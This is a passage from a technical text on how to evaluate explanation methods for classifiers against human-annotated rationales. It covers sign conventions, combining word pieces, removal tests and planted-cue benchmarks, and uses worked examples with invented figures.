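With only two classes, explaining the other class's probability reverses every sign, as in the Larkfield example. Explaining raw scores doesn't guarantee this, because a word could raise both scores, but the result may be close in practice. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) explained the predicted label's raw score, then the difference between that score and the other label's. On two sentiment datasets, the two LRP explanations correlated above 0.99. Eberle and colleagues suggest that with two classes, LRP explanations already contrast one class with the other.

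### Which explainers produce signs

Some explainers have no negative values to deal with.

| What the explainer returns | Examples |
|---|---|
| Contributions for and against the class | Deleting words one at a time, Integrated Gradients, SHAP, gradient times input, basic LRP |
| Contributions in favour only | Grad-CAM, extremal perturbation, versions of LRP that keep only positive values |
| Sizes only | Attention, the length of the gradient |

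Only four of the explainers that Fresz and colleagues tested on images gave negative values: Integrated Gradients, LRP, SHAP and B-cos (a type of network that produces its own explanations). LIME was not one of them, although the linear model it fits can have negative weights. The evaluator therefore has to check the software's output as well as the method's description.

Plain gradients also have signs, but a positive gradient for a pixel means only that making the pixel brighter would raise the score. It doesn't show whether the pixel's current brightness raised or lowered the score. For this reason, Koenen and Wright class plain gradients as measures of sensitivity and consider them unsuitable for measuring contributions. Traditional saliency maps discard the sign by taking absolute values.

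### Four conventions on one sentence

The sentence "The plot drags but the acting is superb" has the gold label "positive". Suppose an explainer divides the classifier's score for "positive" among the eight words. The score is the natural logarithm of the odds of "positive" against "negative". The figures in this example are invented.

| Word | Importance | Marked as support | Marked as relevant |
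|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.02 | no | no |
| plot | −0.10 | no | no |
| drags | −0.60 | no | yes |
| but | 0.20 | no | no |
| the | 0.01 | no | no |
| acting | 0.30 | yes | yes |
| is | 0.05 | no | no |
| superb | 0.80 | yes | yes |

The importances add up to 0.68, which corresponds to a probability of 0.66 for "positive", so the classifier is right.

The last two columns come from two annotators. One was asked to mark the words that support the label, and the other to mark every word that matters to the decision. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) describes the first instruction as the usual one. Under it, every word that doesn't support the gold label counts as unimportant, including both "drags" and "the".

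The second kind of mark, which has no direction, often comes from a different procedure. Joshi and colleagues also describe rationales that mark every word on a list drawn up for the whole task. If a sentiment list includes words of both praise and criticism, it marks "drags" whatever the gold label is. Records of where readers look also lack a direction, since a reader may dwell on a criticism as long as on a compliment.

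An evaluator can handle negative importances in four common ways: keep the signs, set the negative values to zero, take absolute values, or square every importance. The table shows average precision and mass accuracy, both introduced earlier, for both sets of marks.

| Convention | Average precision, support | Average precision, relevant | Mass accuracy, support | Mass accuracy, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
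| Keep signs | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.62 | 0.74 |
| Set negatives to zero | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Absolute values | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Squares | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.95 |

Average precision depends only on the ranking. Ranked by signed value, the words begin "superb", "acting", "but" and end with "drags". The two supporting words come first, so the score against the support marks is (1/1 + 2/2)/2 = 1.00. The marks for everything relevant also include "drags", which is ranked last, so the score against them falls to (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/8)/3 = 0.79. Ranking by absolute value moves "drags" to second place, behind "superb". This raises the score against the marks for everything relevant to 1.00, but it pushes "acting" to third, so the score against the support marks falls to (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83.

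Setting negatives to zero makes "plot" and "drags" tie for last place. The table gives the average over the two possible orders. In long texts, hundreds of words may tie at zero. The evaluator should break these ties at random, because software that keeps the original word order will rank earlier words higher.

Mass accuracy divides the importance of the marked words by the total importance. The words marked as support, "acting" and "superb", have a combined importance of 1.10. Dividing by the sum of the positive importances (1.38) gives 0.80, and dividing by the sum of the absolute values (2.08) gives 0.53. Dividing by the sum of the signed values (0.68) gives 1.62, which is meaningless as a share of the total. If "drags" had an importance of −1.20, the signed sum would shrink to 0.08 and mass accuracy would rise to 13.75.

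As with the Larkfield review, squaring the importances raises mass accuracy against the support marks, from 0.53 to 0.64, without changing the ranking by absolute value.

Rescaling the importances so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1 gives neutral words substantial scores. "Drags" gets 0, "superb" gets 1, and "the" gets 0.44 despite having almost no effect. The ranking stays the same, but mass accuracy against the support marks drops to 0.42 because the neutral words now have most of the mass.

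The convention also affects comparisons between explainers. Three explainers could all analyse this classifier without error, but one might return signed contributions, another only their sizes, and the last only the positive ones. Their average precision would match the rows for kept signs, absolute values and negatives set to zero, respectively. The explainer that returns sizes would come last with the support marks and first with the other set, so the ranking depends on what the annotators were asked to do.

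### What absolute values hide

Researchers who compare two explainers usually ignore signs when they rank features. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives the example of four features with importances of 0.1, −0.9, 0.3 and −0.2, where the second feature ranks first. A separate measure, sign agreement, counts the top features to which both explainers give the same sign. Annotations without a direction have no sign, so an evaluator can't measure sign agreement against them.

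As a result, an explainer could get every sign wrong and still receive the same scores. If the signs of all eight importances were reversed, "superb" would have −0.80 and "drags" would have +0.60. A reader would conclude that the classifier took the praise as criticism and the criticism as praise. The absolute values would be the same, so the scores of 0.83 and 0.53 against the support marks wouldn't change.

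Signed average precision detects the error. "Acting" and "superb" are now in the last two places, so the score against the support marks is (1/7 + 2/8)/2 = 0.20, the lowest possible for two marked words out of eight. Random importances would average 0.43. Mass accuracy with negatives set to zero falls from 0.80 to 0 because neither marked word has a positive importance. Mass accuracy with raw signs stays at 1.62 because the numerator and denominator both change sign, which is another reason never to use this version.

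Some widely used explainers find the right features but get their signs wrong. On the colour-counting network, Zhang and colleagues knew which pixels raised and which lowered the probability of the explained class. They required an F1 score of at least 0.5 as a minimum test of faithfulness. DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks, passed when they ignored the signs, but failed on both the positive and the negative pixels when they scored them separately. DeepSHAP is designed to distinguish positive from negative contributions, but in their examples it gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour.

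Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, scored positive and negative contributions separately on another network with hand-set weights and found a related weakness. Guided Backprop had a precision of 0.70 on pixels that raised the network's score but 0.44 on those that lowered it. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had precisions of 0.70 and 0.47.

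The results show that locating a feature and reporting its direction are separate abilities. Because these networks are artificial, we can't tell from them how often the same explainers get signs wrong on trained networks. Direction is sometimes what is in dispute, as with the phrase "used to be my favorite", which Ju and colleagues discuss, and a score that uses absolute values couldn't have settled that dispute.

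However, a low signed score doesn't prove that the explainer made an error. A classifier trained on sarcastic reviews might treat "superb" as evidence against "positive". A faithful explanation would then give the word a negative importance, even though the annotator saw it as support.

### Wrong predictions reverse the expected signs

Suppose "drags" has a stronger effect on a second classifier, with an importance of −1.60 for "positive", and everything else stays the same. The total is then −0.32, so the probability of "positive" falls to 0.42 and the classifier wrongly predicts "negative".

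If the evaluator explains the predicted label, "negative", every sign reverses. "Drags" gets +1.60 and "superb" gets −0.80. The annotator marked "acting" and "superb" as support for "positive", so those words should have negative importances in an explanation of "negative". Ranking by signed value lowers the explainer's score when it correctly gives them negative importances.

| Explained class | Signed average precision, support marks | Absolute average precision, support marks |
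|---|---|---|
| Gold label ("positive") | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Predicted label ("negative") | 0.20 | 0.58 |

The absolute score is the same for both classes, because reversing the signs doesn't affect it. It is below the earlier 0.83 because "drags" now has the largest importance.

This mistake can make an explainer seem better on a more accurate model. If every review resembled this sentence, explaining the predicted label would give an average signed score of 0.96 for a model that is right 95% of the time and 0.84 for one that is right 80% of the time, even if the explainer made no errors on either. The evaluator can avoid the problem by scoring only the reviews the model classified correctly or by explaining the gold label. In a two-class task, the evaluator can often fix existing results by multiplying the importances by −1 wherever the prediction was wrong. The fix is exact if the explainer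 used probabilities or log-odds, and approximate if it used a separate raw score for each class.

This shortcut doesn't work with more than two classes. If a classifier labels a nurse as a surgeon, the words that count against "surgeon" may count as evidence for "dentist" or "physician" as much as for "nurse". The evaluator then has to run the explainer again for the gold label.

### Adding up word pieces

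Language models usually split rarer words into pieces, and an explainer gives each piece its own importance. Annotators mark whole words, so the evaluator has to combine the pieces. If the pieces have different signs, the word's importance depends on whether the evaluator combines them before or after removing the signs.

Suppose the model in the first example splits "drags" into "drag", with an importance of −1.10, and "s", with +0.50. These add up to the −0.60 in the table above. The other words are single pieces.

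| Rule for combining the pieces | Score of "drags" | Its rank | Average precision, support | Average precision, relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add, keep the sign | −0.60 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Add, then take the absolute value | 0.60 | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Take absolute values, then add | 1.60 | 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Keep the largest signed value | +0.50 | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

Taking absolute values first makes "drags" the most important word in the sentence, ahead of "superb". Its score of 1.60 adds 0.50 of support to 1.10 of opposition, although the two largely cancel out. The effect grows with the number of pieces. A long name split into five pieces with small random importances can outscore a short word that mattered, because the errors add up.

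The last rule, max-pooling, has a different fault when the values keep their signs. It gives "drags" a positive score because one of its pieces is positive, and moves it ahead of "acting" in the signed ranking. Eberle and colleagues use max-pooling to combine pieces into words, then select as many top words as the annotators marked. With signed values, this can select a word that counted against the label overall.

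If an explainer's importances are meant to add up to the model's score, adding the importances of a word's pieces with their signs gives the whole word's contribution, and the evaluator should take absolute values only after that. The same order makes sense when annotators marked phrases or sentences and the evaluator wants one number for each, because summing absolute values over a sentence would mostly measure its length. Plain gradients aren't contributions, so adding them doesn't have the same justification, and any rule for combining them is a convention that the evaluator has to report.

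### Colour channels and the choice of a pooling rule

Images raise the same issue, because an explainer may give separate importances to each pixel's red, green and blue values, while an annotator's outline covers whole pixels. For example, an explainer might give one pixel both positive and negative importances and another only negative ones.

| Rule | Pixel with +0.5, −0.4, +0.1 | Pixel with −0.5, −0.1, −0.1 |
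|---|---|---|
| Add, then set a negative total to zero | 0.20 | 0 |
| Set negatives to zero, then add the squares | 0.26 | 0 |
| Add the squares | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Largest absolute value | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Value furthest from zero, with its sign | +0.50 | −0.50 |

Brandt and colleagues use the last rule, which preserves the direction. The other four make every value positive or zero, and only some of them give the second pixel any importance.

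When Arras and colleagues built CLEVR-XAI, the test with computer-generated scenes and questions, they found no consensus on how to combine the channels, so they tried ten pooling rules. Four of these set negative values to zero first. For each explainer and each measure, they reported the highest-scoring rule.

The best rule for rank accuracy was to take the largest absolute value, and the best for mass accuracy was to sum the squares, in some cases after setting negatives to zero. Integrated Gradients, which returns both signs, did best on mass accuracy when its negative importances were dropped, and best on rank accuracy when they counted in full. Its two published scores, 0.71 and 0.53, therefore treat negative importances in the same explanations in opposite ways.

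The comparison between explainers is fairer than this suggests, because neither the leading version of LRP nor the plain gradient's best version on mass accuracy had negative values to set to zero. The LRP version keeps only positive contributions, and the gradient version is squared. On mass accuracy, the explainers were in effect all scored on their positive values. The success of squares on this measure is less informative, since squaring concentrates mass on the largest importances, which tend to lie on the object.

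Choosing a rule by its score can bias the result if the same questions are used to choose the rule and report its score. Arras and colleagues acknowledge doing this and note that tuning in machine learning normally uses separate data. With nearly 40,000 questions, chance has almost no effect. The mass accuracy of Integrated Gradients varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.27, so its average is uncertain by only about 0.001. On 100 annotated texts with the same spread, the uncertainty would be 0.027. The best of ten equally good rules would then score about 0.04 above their true average, if their errors were independent. Real rules overlap, so the gain would be smaller, but many published differences between explainers are no larger than that.

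Reporting each explainer under its best setting adds a second bias, which doesn't shrink with more data. A user without annotations couldn't find that setting. Explainers with more settings to try gain more from this bias. Grad-CAM returns a single positive map, so it had no pooling rule to choose.

Arras and colleagues reused their chosen settings on the complex questions without retuning them, and the explainers ranked in largely the same order. This is reassuring, although the complex questions use the same 10,000 images. An evaluator with a small dataset can choose the convention on one half and report scores on the other. Deriving the convention from the annotators' instructions is better still, because it requires no scores.

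### A case for absolute values

Absolute values are sometimes the right choice. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (Bin Zaqy and Bent, 2026) studies networks that predict angles and directions, such as the time of day from a photograph of a plant. These networks produce a vector, and a fixed final step takes its direction and discards its length.

A controlled test used generated images with two halves. The first half determines the direction of the vector, and the second determines only its length. The second half can't affect the prediction, so any importance there is an error, whether positive or negative. The score is the share of absolute importance that falls on the first half, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Standard Grad-CAM scored 0.498 when the prediction was an angle and 0.281 when it was a direction in three dimensions. A version that takes the final step into account scored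 above 0.999 on both.

When a model predicts a time of day, a feature with positive importance moves the prediction later, and one with negative importance moves it earlier. Both help determine the answer, so the sign doesn't show whether a feature counts for or against it. Bin Zaqy and Bent point out that setting negative values to zero, a common step in one family of explainers, would discard real contributions here.

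Positive and negative values can also cancel out when averaged. One of their explainers covers overlapping patches of the image and averages the effects at each pixel. To test it, they deleted the pixels it ranked highest and measured how far the prediction moved. On one network, the average shift was 4.74 hours when the explainer averaged signed effects and 6.86 hours when it averaged their absolute values. They consider this consistent with cancellation between overlapping patches.

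They tested the signs separately by deleting each of the 100 pixels with the highest positive importance, one at a time, and counting how often the prediction moved in the opposite direction, as it should. Chance is 50%. A form of Integrated Gradients adapted to angles scored between 52% and 74% on four networks, and they don't consider the lowest results distinguishable from chance. The adapted Grad-CAM scored 66% on one network and 49% after they trained the same architecture again. Integrated Gradients was still better than any Grad-CAM variant at finding pixels whose removal moved the prediction.

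The argument for absolute values holds only if the marks cover everything that can affect the output. The two-part images are built so that they do, but a human rationale that marks only supporting evidence leaves some of it out. In the example sentence, "drags" is unmarked but affects the score, so counting its 0.60 as misplaced importance penalises a correct explanation.

### Annotations that have a direction

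The conflict between conventions goes away if the annotations have signs too. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank tags individual words for sentiment on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Ju and colleagues list several studies that compare importances with these tags. In the example sentence, "superb" might be tagged +2, "drags" −1 and all the other words 0. The original importances match the signs of both nonzero tags, and the reversed ones match neither.

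The tags describe sentiment, not support for a particular label, so the evaluator has to reverse them when the explained class is "negative". They also don't depend on context. "Good" has a positive tag even in "not good", where a competent classifier may count it against "positive". "Acting" is neutral by itself, although an annotator who reads the whole sentence would mark it as part of the praise. Like any human annotations, the tags don't show what the classifier relied on.

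Asking annotators for evidence on both sides solves the problem of context. In the example sentence, they would mark "acting" and "superb" as evidence for "positive", and "plot" and "drags" as evidence for "negative". The evaluator ranks the words from most positive to most negative importance to score them against the first set, and from most negative to most positive to score them against the second. The original importances get 1.00 on both sets, and the reversed ones get 0.20 on both. Having both sets also lets the evaluator use wrong predictions. When the second classifier predicts "negative", the evaluator can explain that label and compare the explanation with the evidence for "negative". The explanation again scores 1.00.

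This is the text equivalent of the separate masks in *AttributionLab*, which has one mask for pixels that raise the score, one for pixels that lower it, and their union for tests that ignore sign. For explainers that return only positive contributions, such as Grad-CAM, Zhang and colleagues use the positive mask alone, so that these explainers aren't penalised for omitting negative contributions they weren't designed to report.

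For images, existing labels can supply a direction. Fresz and colleagues put four photographs into a two-by-two grid, two from the explained class and two from other classes. They count importance as correct if it is positive on the first two photographs or negative on the others. This gives them the equivalents of true and false positives and negatives, from which they compute precision, recall and similar measures. The method assumes that the evidence for a class is mainly in the photographs with that label. It also has no category for neutral features, although a patch of sky in a photograph from another class may deserve an importance of zero.

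With more than two classes, annotators need to know which alternative to argue against. Eberle and colleagues collected two sets of marks on 100 short biographies of people in five medical professions. For the first set, annotators marked the words that explained why a person was described as, for example, a surgeon. For the second, they marked the words that explained why the person was described as a surgeon rather than a physician. Rationales for the second question were shorter, averaging four words instead of eight. In one biography, annotators marked "medical degree" only for the first question, presumably because physicians have one too.

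The matching explanation of the model covers the difference between its two scores, so words that favour "physician" over "surgeon" get a negative importance. Changing the question made little difference to the agreement. Across all professions, the agreement scores for the two kinds of explanation and the two kinds of marks differed by at most 0.06. This suggests that evaluators needn't collect marks for every pair of classes just to measure support. It doesn't test negative importances, because both questions asked for reasons in favour of the gold label and nobody marked the evidence for the alternative.

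### Choosing a convention

Most evaluators have to work with existing annotations. They can start by checking whether an annotator who followed the instructions would have marked "drags" in a positive review. An annotator told to mark every word that matters to the decision would have marked it, but one told to mark words that support the label, or words whose removal would lower their confidence in it, would not.

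| What the annotators marked | Explained class | Treatment of signs |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the gold label | Gold label, on every input | Rank by signed value; set negatives to zero for mass accuracy |
| Everything relevant, for or against | Gold label; with two classes, either will do | Absolute values, taken after adding up word pieces; check the signs separately |
| Evidence for each class separately | Any class that has marks | Score positive importances against marks for that class, and negative ones against marks for the others |
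| Unknown | Gold label | Report both signed and absolute scores |

Object outlines drawn for another purpose belong in the last row, because nobody asked the annotators whether each part of the object counts for or against the label. When the instructions are missing, mixed reviews are the most informative texts to read. If the marks on positive reviews regularly include complaints, the annotators probably marked everything relevant.

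Reporting both scores takes almost no extra computation, because the explainer has to run only once. On support marks, a signed score far below the absolute score suggests that the explanation gives the right words the wrong signs. The simplest cause is code that computes the explanation for the wrong class, so the evaluator should rule that out before looking for a fault in the explainer or the model.

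## Checking whether the model used the annotated evidence

An evaluator can test whether a classifier depends on the marked words without running an explainer. The simplest way is to delete those words and measure how far the classifier's confidence in its prediction falls. This compares H, the words the annotator marked, directly with M, the words the model relied on.

### Deleting the marks and keeping only the marks

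DeYoung and colleagues included two removal tests in ERASER. Let *p* be the probability of the label that the model predicts for the full input *x*, and let *r* be a chosen set of words. Comprehensiveness is the fall in *p* when the evaluator deletes those words, and sufficiency is the fall when the evaluator deletes everything else:

comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r* alone)

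If the model relied on *r*, the first number should be high and the second low. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* counts negative differences as zero and subtracts the second number from 1, so that a high value is good on both tests. The figures below use that version.

DeYoung and colleagues applied the tests to words that explanation methods had chosen. But *r* can also be the human rationale, in which case the result concerns only the model and the words that annotators marked.

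The classifier gives the Larkfield review a probability of 0.80 for "positive". Suppose this probability falls to 0.45 without the two marked phrases, "the cast is wonderful" and "I left smiling", and is 0.70 with those phrases alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35, and sufficiency is 1 − (0.80 − 0.70) = 0.90.

Whether 0.35 is a lot depends on what the classifier predicts when it has no text at all. If it gives an empty review a probability of 0.30 for "positive", the whole text is worth only 0.50, and deleting the marks removes most of that. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* calls this 0.50 the null difference and uses it to rescale both scores:

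normalised comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / null difference = 0.35/0.50 = 0.70

normalised sufficiency = 1 − (1 − sufficiency)/null difference = 1 − 0.10/0.50 = 0.80

Values outside the range from 0 to 1 are cut off at its ends. The two scores are most useful together.

| Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The prediction depends on the marks, and they are enough to produce it |
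| Low | High | The marks are enough, but so is something the annotator left unmarked |
| High | Low | The model needs the marks together with unmarked context |
| Low | Low | The model relies mostly on something else |

The marks justify the gold label, so on inputs the model gets wrong the evaluator should track the probability of the gold label instead.

### Human rationales on six datasets

*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* ran these tests on human marks from six datasets. Three involve classifying a single text: Wikipedia comments that may contain personal attacks, snippets of film reviews, and full film reviews. The other three, MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI, require the model to relate one text to another. The researchers trained four kinds of model on each dataset: two simple ones (logistic regression and random forests) and two neural networks (an LSTM, which reads a text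 word by word, and RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT).

Deleting the text that annotators had marked lowered the probability RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four models, gave its predicted label by 0.3 to 0.5 on average, depending on the dataset. The drop was largest on e-SNLI and second largest on the full film reviews, even though annotators hadn't marked all the evidence in those reviews. Deleting the marked text made very little difference for the two simple models.

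The simple models scored better on sufficiency largely because they are less confident, so their confidence has less room to fall when text is removed. On five of the six datasets, the marked words alone preserved the predictions of logistic regression or random forests better than RoBERTa's, but rescaling by the null difference largely removed this advantage.

The averages cover very different cases, as four of the paper's examples show.

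| Input | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim about an album's release year, with a source text | 0.005 | 0.224 | The annotator left out the album's title |
| A comment with two insults | 1.0 | 0.001 | The annotator marked only one of them |
| A man "sits" on a couch in one sentence and is "laying" on it in the other | 0.002 | 0.999 | The model hadn't learned that these two words are enough for a contradiction |
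| A friendly comment with nothing marked | 0.971 | 0.0 | The model predicts "no attack" even for an empty text |

The first two problems come from the marks, the third from the model, and the fourth from the unscaled score, which is misleading because it makes an empty rationale seem almost perfectly sufficient. Annotators of the Wikipedia comments had to highlight personal attacks, so they marked about 35% of the words in attacking comments and less than 5% in harmless ones. Sufficiency was higher for the harmless comments before rescaling but much lower afterwards, because the marks in those comments were barely more informative than no text.

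In FEVER, deleting the evidence lowered RoBERTa's confidence more for refuted claims than for supported ones, but this gap nearly disappeared once the researchers rescaled the results to account for the model's default prediction. A gap remained in the full film reviews and MultiRC, where RoBERTa depended more on the annotated evidence when the label was "negative" or "false" than when it was "positive" or "true". An evaluator who pools the classes would miss this difference and would judge explainers of positive reviews against evidence that mattered less to the model.

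RoBERTa's accuracy levelled off after one pass through the training data, but its comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores kept fluctuating. A test result therefore applies only to one saved version of a model, and the evaluator has to repeat the test after retraining.

A further experiment deleted a growing random share of the marked words. On the three single-text datasets, sufficiency fell slowly and comprehensiveness quickly. This suggests that a few of the marked words were enough for the prediction, and that any of them left in the remaining text could support it. On e-SNLI and MultiRC the pattern was mostly the reverse, which suggests that the model needed the marked words in combination. So even when a film review passes both removal tests, the model may not have needed every marked phrase, and an explainer that reports only two of eight could be right.

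### Keeping the inputs that pass

The removal tests can replace the correct-only filter, which was a poor way to find inputs on which the model used the annotated evidence. This could make a considerable difference for *QUACKIE*, in which models classify whether a passage contains the answer to a question. The benchmark treats the sentence with the answer as the correct explanation, and it uses only passages that the model correctly classifies as containing an answer.

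To check this ground truth, the researchers deleted the answer sentence. On the main dataset, the probability of "answerable" fell by an average of 0.70 for one model and 0.62 for the other. When they kept only the answer sentence, it fell by 0.04 and 0.03. They conclude that the sentence is both necessary and sufficient.

The evidence is much stronger for "sufficient". The second model's probabilities were so extreme that each change was close to 0 or 1, so an average fall of 0.62 means its prediction changed for roughly 62% of the passages. For the other 38%, it still predicted that the passage contained an answer after the answer sentence was removed. The model had classified all of these passages correctly before the removal, and the benchmark scores explainers on all of them.

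A stricter evaluator could keep an input only if it meets these conditions:

1. Normalised comprehensiveness and normalised sufficiency both exceed a threshold chosen in advance, such as 0.5.
2. Deleting the marked words lowers the score more than deleting the same number of unmarked words, in nearly all of several random draws.

The second condition is needed because deleting any words can lower a prediction. In ERASER's film reviews, deleting random words lowered the prediction by 0.058 on average.

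In the earlier invented dataset, a classifier uses the marked words in 700 reviews and the studio's name in 300. If 675 of the 700 and 75 of the 300 pass the removal tests, the evaluator keeps 750 reviews, and the classifier uses the marked words in 90% of them. The correct-only filter raised that share from 70% to just 73.5%.

This still does not rank the explainers correctly. On the 750 reviews, the faithful explainer scores 0.90 and the list of sentiment words scores 1.00. The evaluator can fix this by also scoring the reviews that failed the tests, where a faithful explainer should mostly disagree with the marks.

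| Explainer | Agreement, reviews that passed | Agreement, reviews that failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Noisy | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| Word list | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The difference ranks the three correctly. It equals 0.8(*a* − *b*), where *a* and *b* are the shares of ordinary and shortcut reviews on which the explainer reports the marked words. Reporting the marked words now counts in an explainer's favour only when the classifier used them. In real data, the reviews that fail may also be harder or less carefully annotated, so the evaluator should check that the word list scores about the same in both groups.

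### What removal tests get wrong

Deleting the marked phrases from the Larkfield review leaves "Another Larkfield film. The plot is thin, but and." The classifier's training data probably contained no sentences like this, and its confidence may fall just because the text is broken. Comparing with random deletions helps control for this, since those break the text too.

Another remedy is to retrain the model on shortened texts so that they become familiar. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* did this with RoBERTa, using only the marked words for both training and testing. On four of the six datasets, the retrained model was more accurate on marked words than the model trained on full texts. Human marks had therefore seemed insufficient partly because the input was unfamiliar. On MultiRC, even the original model was more accurate when given only the marked sentences, although its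 average sufficiency was 0.85. Its confidence in its original predictions had fallen, but some of those predictions were wrong.

Retraining produces a different model, which may not use the same features as the original. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that uses only one of two equally informative features. If the evaluator removes that feature and retrains, the new model can use the other and be just as accurate. The evaluator would then wrongly conclude that the original model hadn't needed the first feature. Retraining is a good way to test whether the marks contain enough information for the task, but it doesn't reliably show what an existing model used.

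Duplicated evidence can distort the results even without retraining. Zhou and colleagues consider a model that gives a positive answer if either of two features is present. When both are present, removing either one changes nothing, so each looks useless. Deleting the whole rationale at once avoids this problem if the annotator marked both copies, but not if they marked only one, as with the comment that contained two insults. High sufficiency with low comprehensiveness is a sign that the annotator may have left a copy unmarked.

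The most serious objection concerns how the evaluator changes the text. Ju and colleagues compared three explainers of a BERT sentiment classifier. Leave-one-out deletes each word in turn. Marg replaces each word with alternatives that BERT considers likely in that position. HEDGE splits the text into smaller and smaller spans and scores each span by blanking out the rest of the text. They tested each explainer with three kinds of change to the text. Higher scores are better in every row.

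| Change to the text | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the important words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replace the important words with likely alternatives | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Blank out the unimportant words | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each explainer scores best when the test resembles its own method. Ju and colleagues argue that a removal test is itself an explainer, so it measures the similarity between two explainers rather than faithfulness. They advise against using such tests for quantitative comparisons.

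The table supports a weaker conclusion than this. Marg's lead in the second row is only 0.013. The third row differs in both method and question, because blanking out unimportant words tests whether the important ones are sufficient, while the other rows test whether they are necessary. An explainer could well be better at one than the other. A removal test does show how the model's output responds to that particular change, but it is a problem to treat one kind of change as the definition of reliance.

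The same bias may affect ERASER's results for film reviews. The table shows the average precisions given earlier alongside comprehensiveness, which is averaged over deletions of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

| Explainer | Agreement with human marks | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 |

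Agreement with people's marks and the deletion test rank the three explainers in opposite orders. Attention agrees most with the marks but does worst when the words are deleted, so agreement is no substitute for a faithfulness test here. The rankings don't establish that LIME is the most faithful or that people's marks are a bad guide, because a deletion test suits LIME, which itself works by removing words and observing the output.

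Checking human annotations is less vulnerable to this bias than ranking explainers, because the check does not compare explainers. Which inputs pass may still depend on whether the tests delete or replace parts of the input, and a set chosen by deletion will favour explainers that also use deletion. An evaluator can run the tests once with deletion and once with replacement, and keep only the inputs that pass both versions.

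### Planting a cue that the model has to use

Removal tests are meant to show what an existing model relied on. Zhou and colleagues instead alter the training data so that the model must rely on a known feature, as they did with the randomly relabelled and watermarked bird photographs.

The argument that the model must use the cue rests on accuracy. Suppose there are two classes, and each image keeps its original label with probability *r* and otherwise gets the other label. A model that doesn't use the cue can't have an expected accuracy above the larger of *r* and 1 − *r*. With *r* = 0.5, the limit is 50%. The chance of reaching 95% on 200 test images by luck is then below 10⁻⁴⁰, so a network that reaches it must have used the cue.

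An explanation can also be correct if it highlights the place where a cue is missing. If only positive images have a watermark in the corner, a network can recognise a negative image by its empty corner. Zhou and colleagues therefore count the region as relevant for both classes, and criticise earlier tests for not doing so. The explainers they tested often found a watermark that was there but had more trouble locating where one was missing.

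Networks had to use the cue more to become more accurate during training, so explainers should have given the altered region steadily more importance. Only SHAP did so consistently, and only for watermarks. SHAP found large watermarks more easily than small ones, which is a drawback because people most need explainers for cues they would otherwise overlook.

Zhou and colleagues ran a test on text using beer reviews. They labelled the reviews positive or negative at random, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The classifiers were more than 97% accurate, so they had to be using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received an average of only 10.3% of the attention over eleven training runs, so treating attention as an explanation would have missed nearly all of what the classifiers relied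 on.

They also tested models that first select some words and then classify the review from those words alone. In the simple version, nearly all the models selected the articles almost perfectly. In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review depended on the label, but the models often selected articles from the other half too. A reader would think those articles were important, although they had no connection with the label.

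An evaluator could randomly relabel a dataset that already has human marks, then add such a cue. The words people marked as praise would no longer predict the label, so an accurate model would have to use the articles. A faithful explainer should then agree with the marks no better than chance. If an explainer still agrees with them about as well as on the original data, its agreement never depended on what the model used.

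The ground truth can be wrong even when researchers design the data. Zhou and colleagues re-examined an earlier test in which the background of each photograph perfectly matched its label, "dog" or "bird". Its designers had claimed that correct explanations should highlight only the background. But a network trained on those images could classify them accurately from the animal, the background, or both. Random relabelling fixes this by making the animal uninformative about the label.

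*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) describes similar failures for graph neural networks, which classify structures made of connected points, such as molecules. The network may never use the connections that the designers planted, either because other connections carry the same information or because it predicts one class by default and needs evidence only for the other. Faithful explanations then score lower. Before using a planted cue as ground truth, the evaluator should remove it and check that accuracy falls to the level expected without it.

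Results from planted cues may not carry over to ordinary data. The ground truth is most certain when *r* is 0.5, but then nothing in the image except the watermark is informative, which is unlike any real task. When *r* is 0.8, the birds are informative too, so the task is more realistic but the ground truth is less exact. A near-perfect network can then divide its reliance between the bird and the watermark in many ways. By the Shapley calculation that Zhou and colleagues use, the watermark's share can be anything from 1.5 − *r*, or 0.70, to 1. A watermark is also simpler and more local than many natural shortcuts, such as a writer's style.

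A failure is still informative, because an explainer that misses an obvious cue on which a network wholly depends gives little reason to trust it with a subtle one. Passing such a test proves less than failing it. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) proposes five tiers of evidence for explainers. It places tests with a known ground truth in the fourth tier, together with trials on dozens of varied tasks, and reserves the top tier for explainers whose output leads to predictions that new experiments confirm. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining the real model, developers train one that is guaranteed to use a known feature and check that the explainer finds it.

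### Language models that answer from documents

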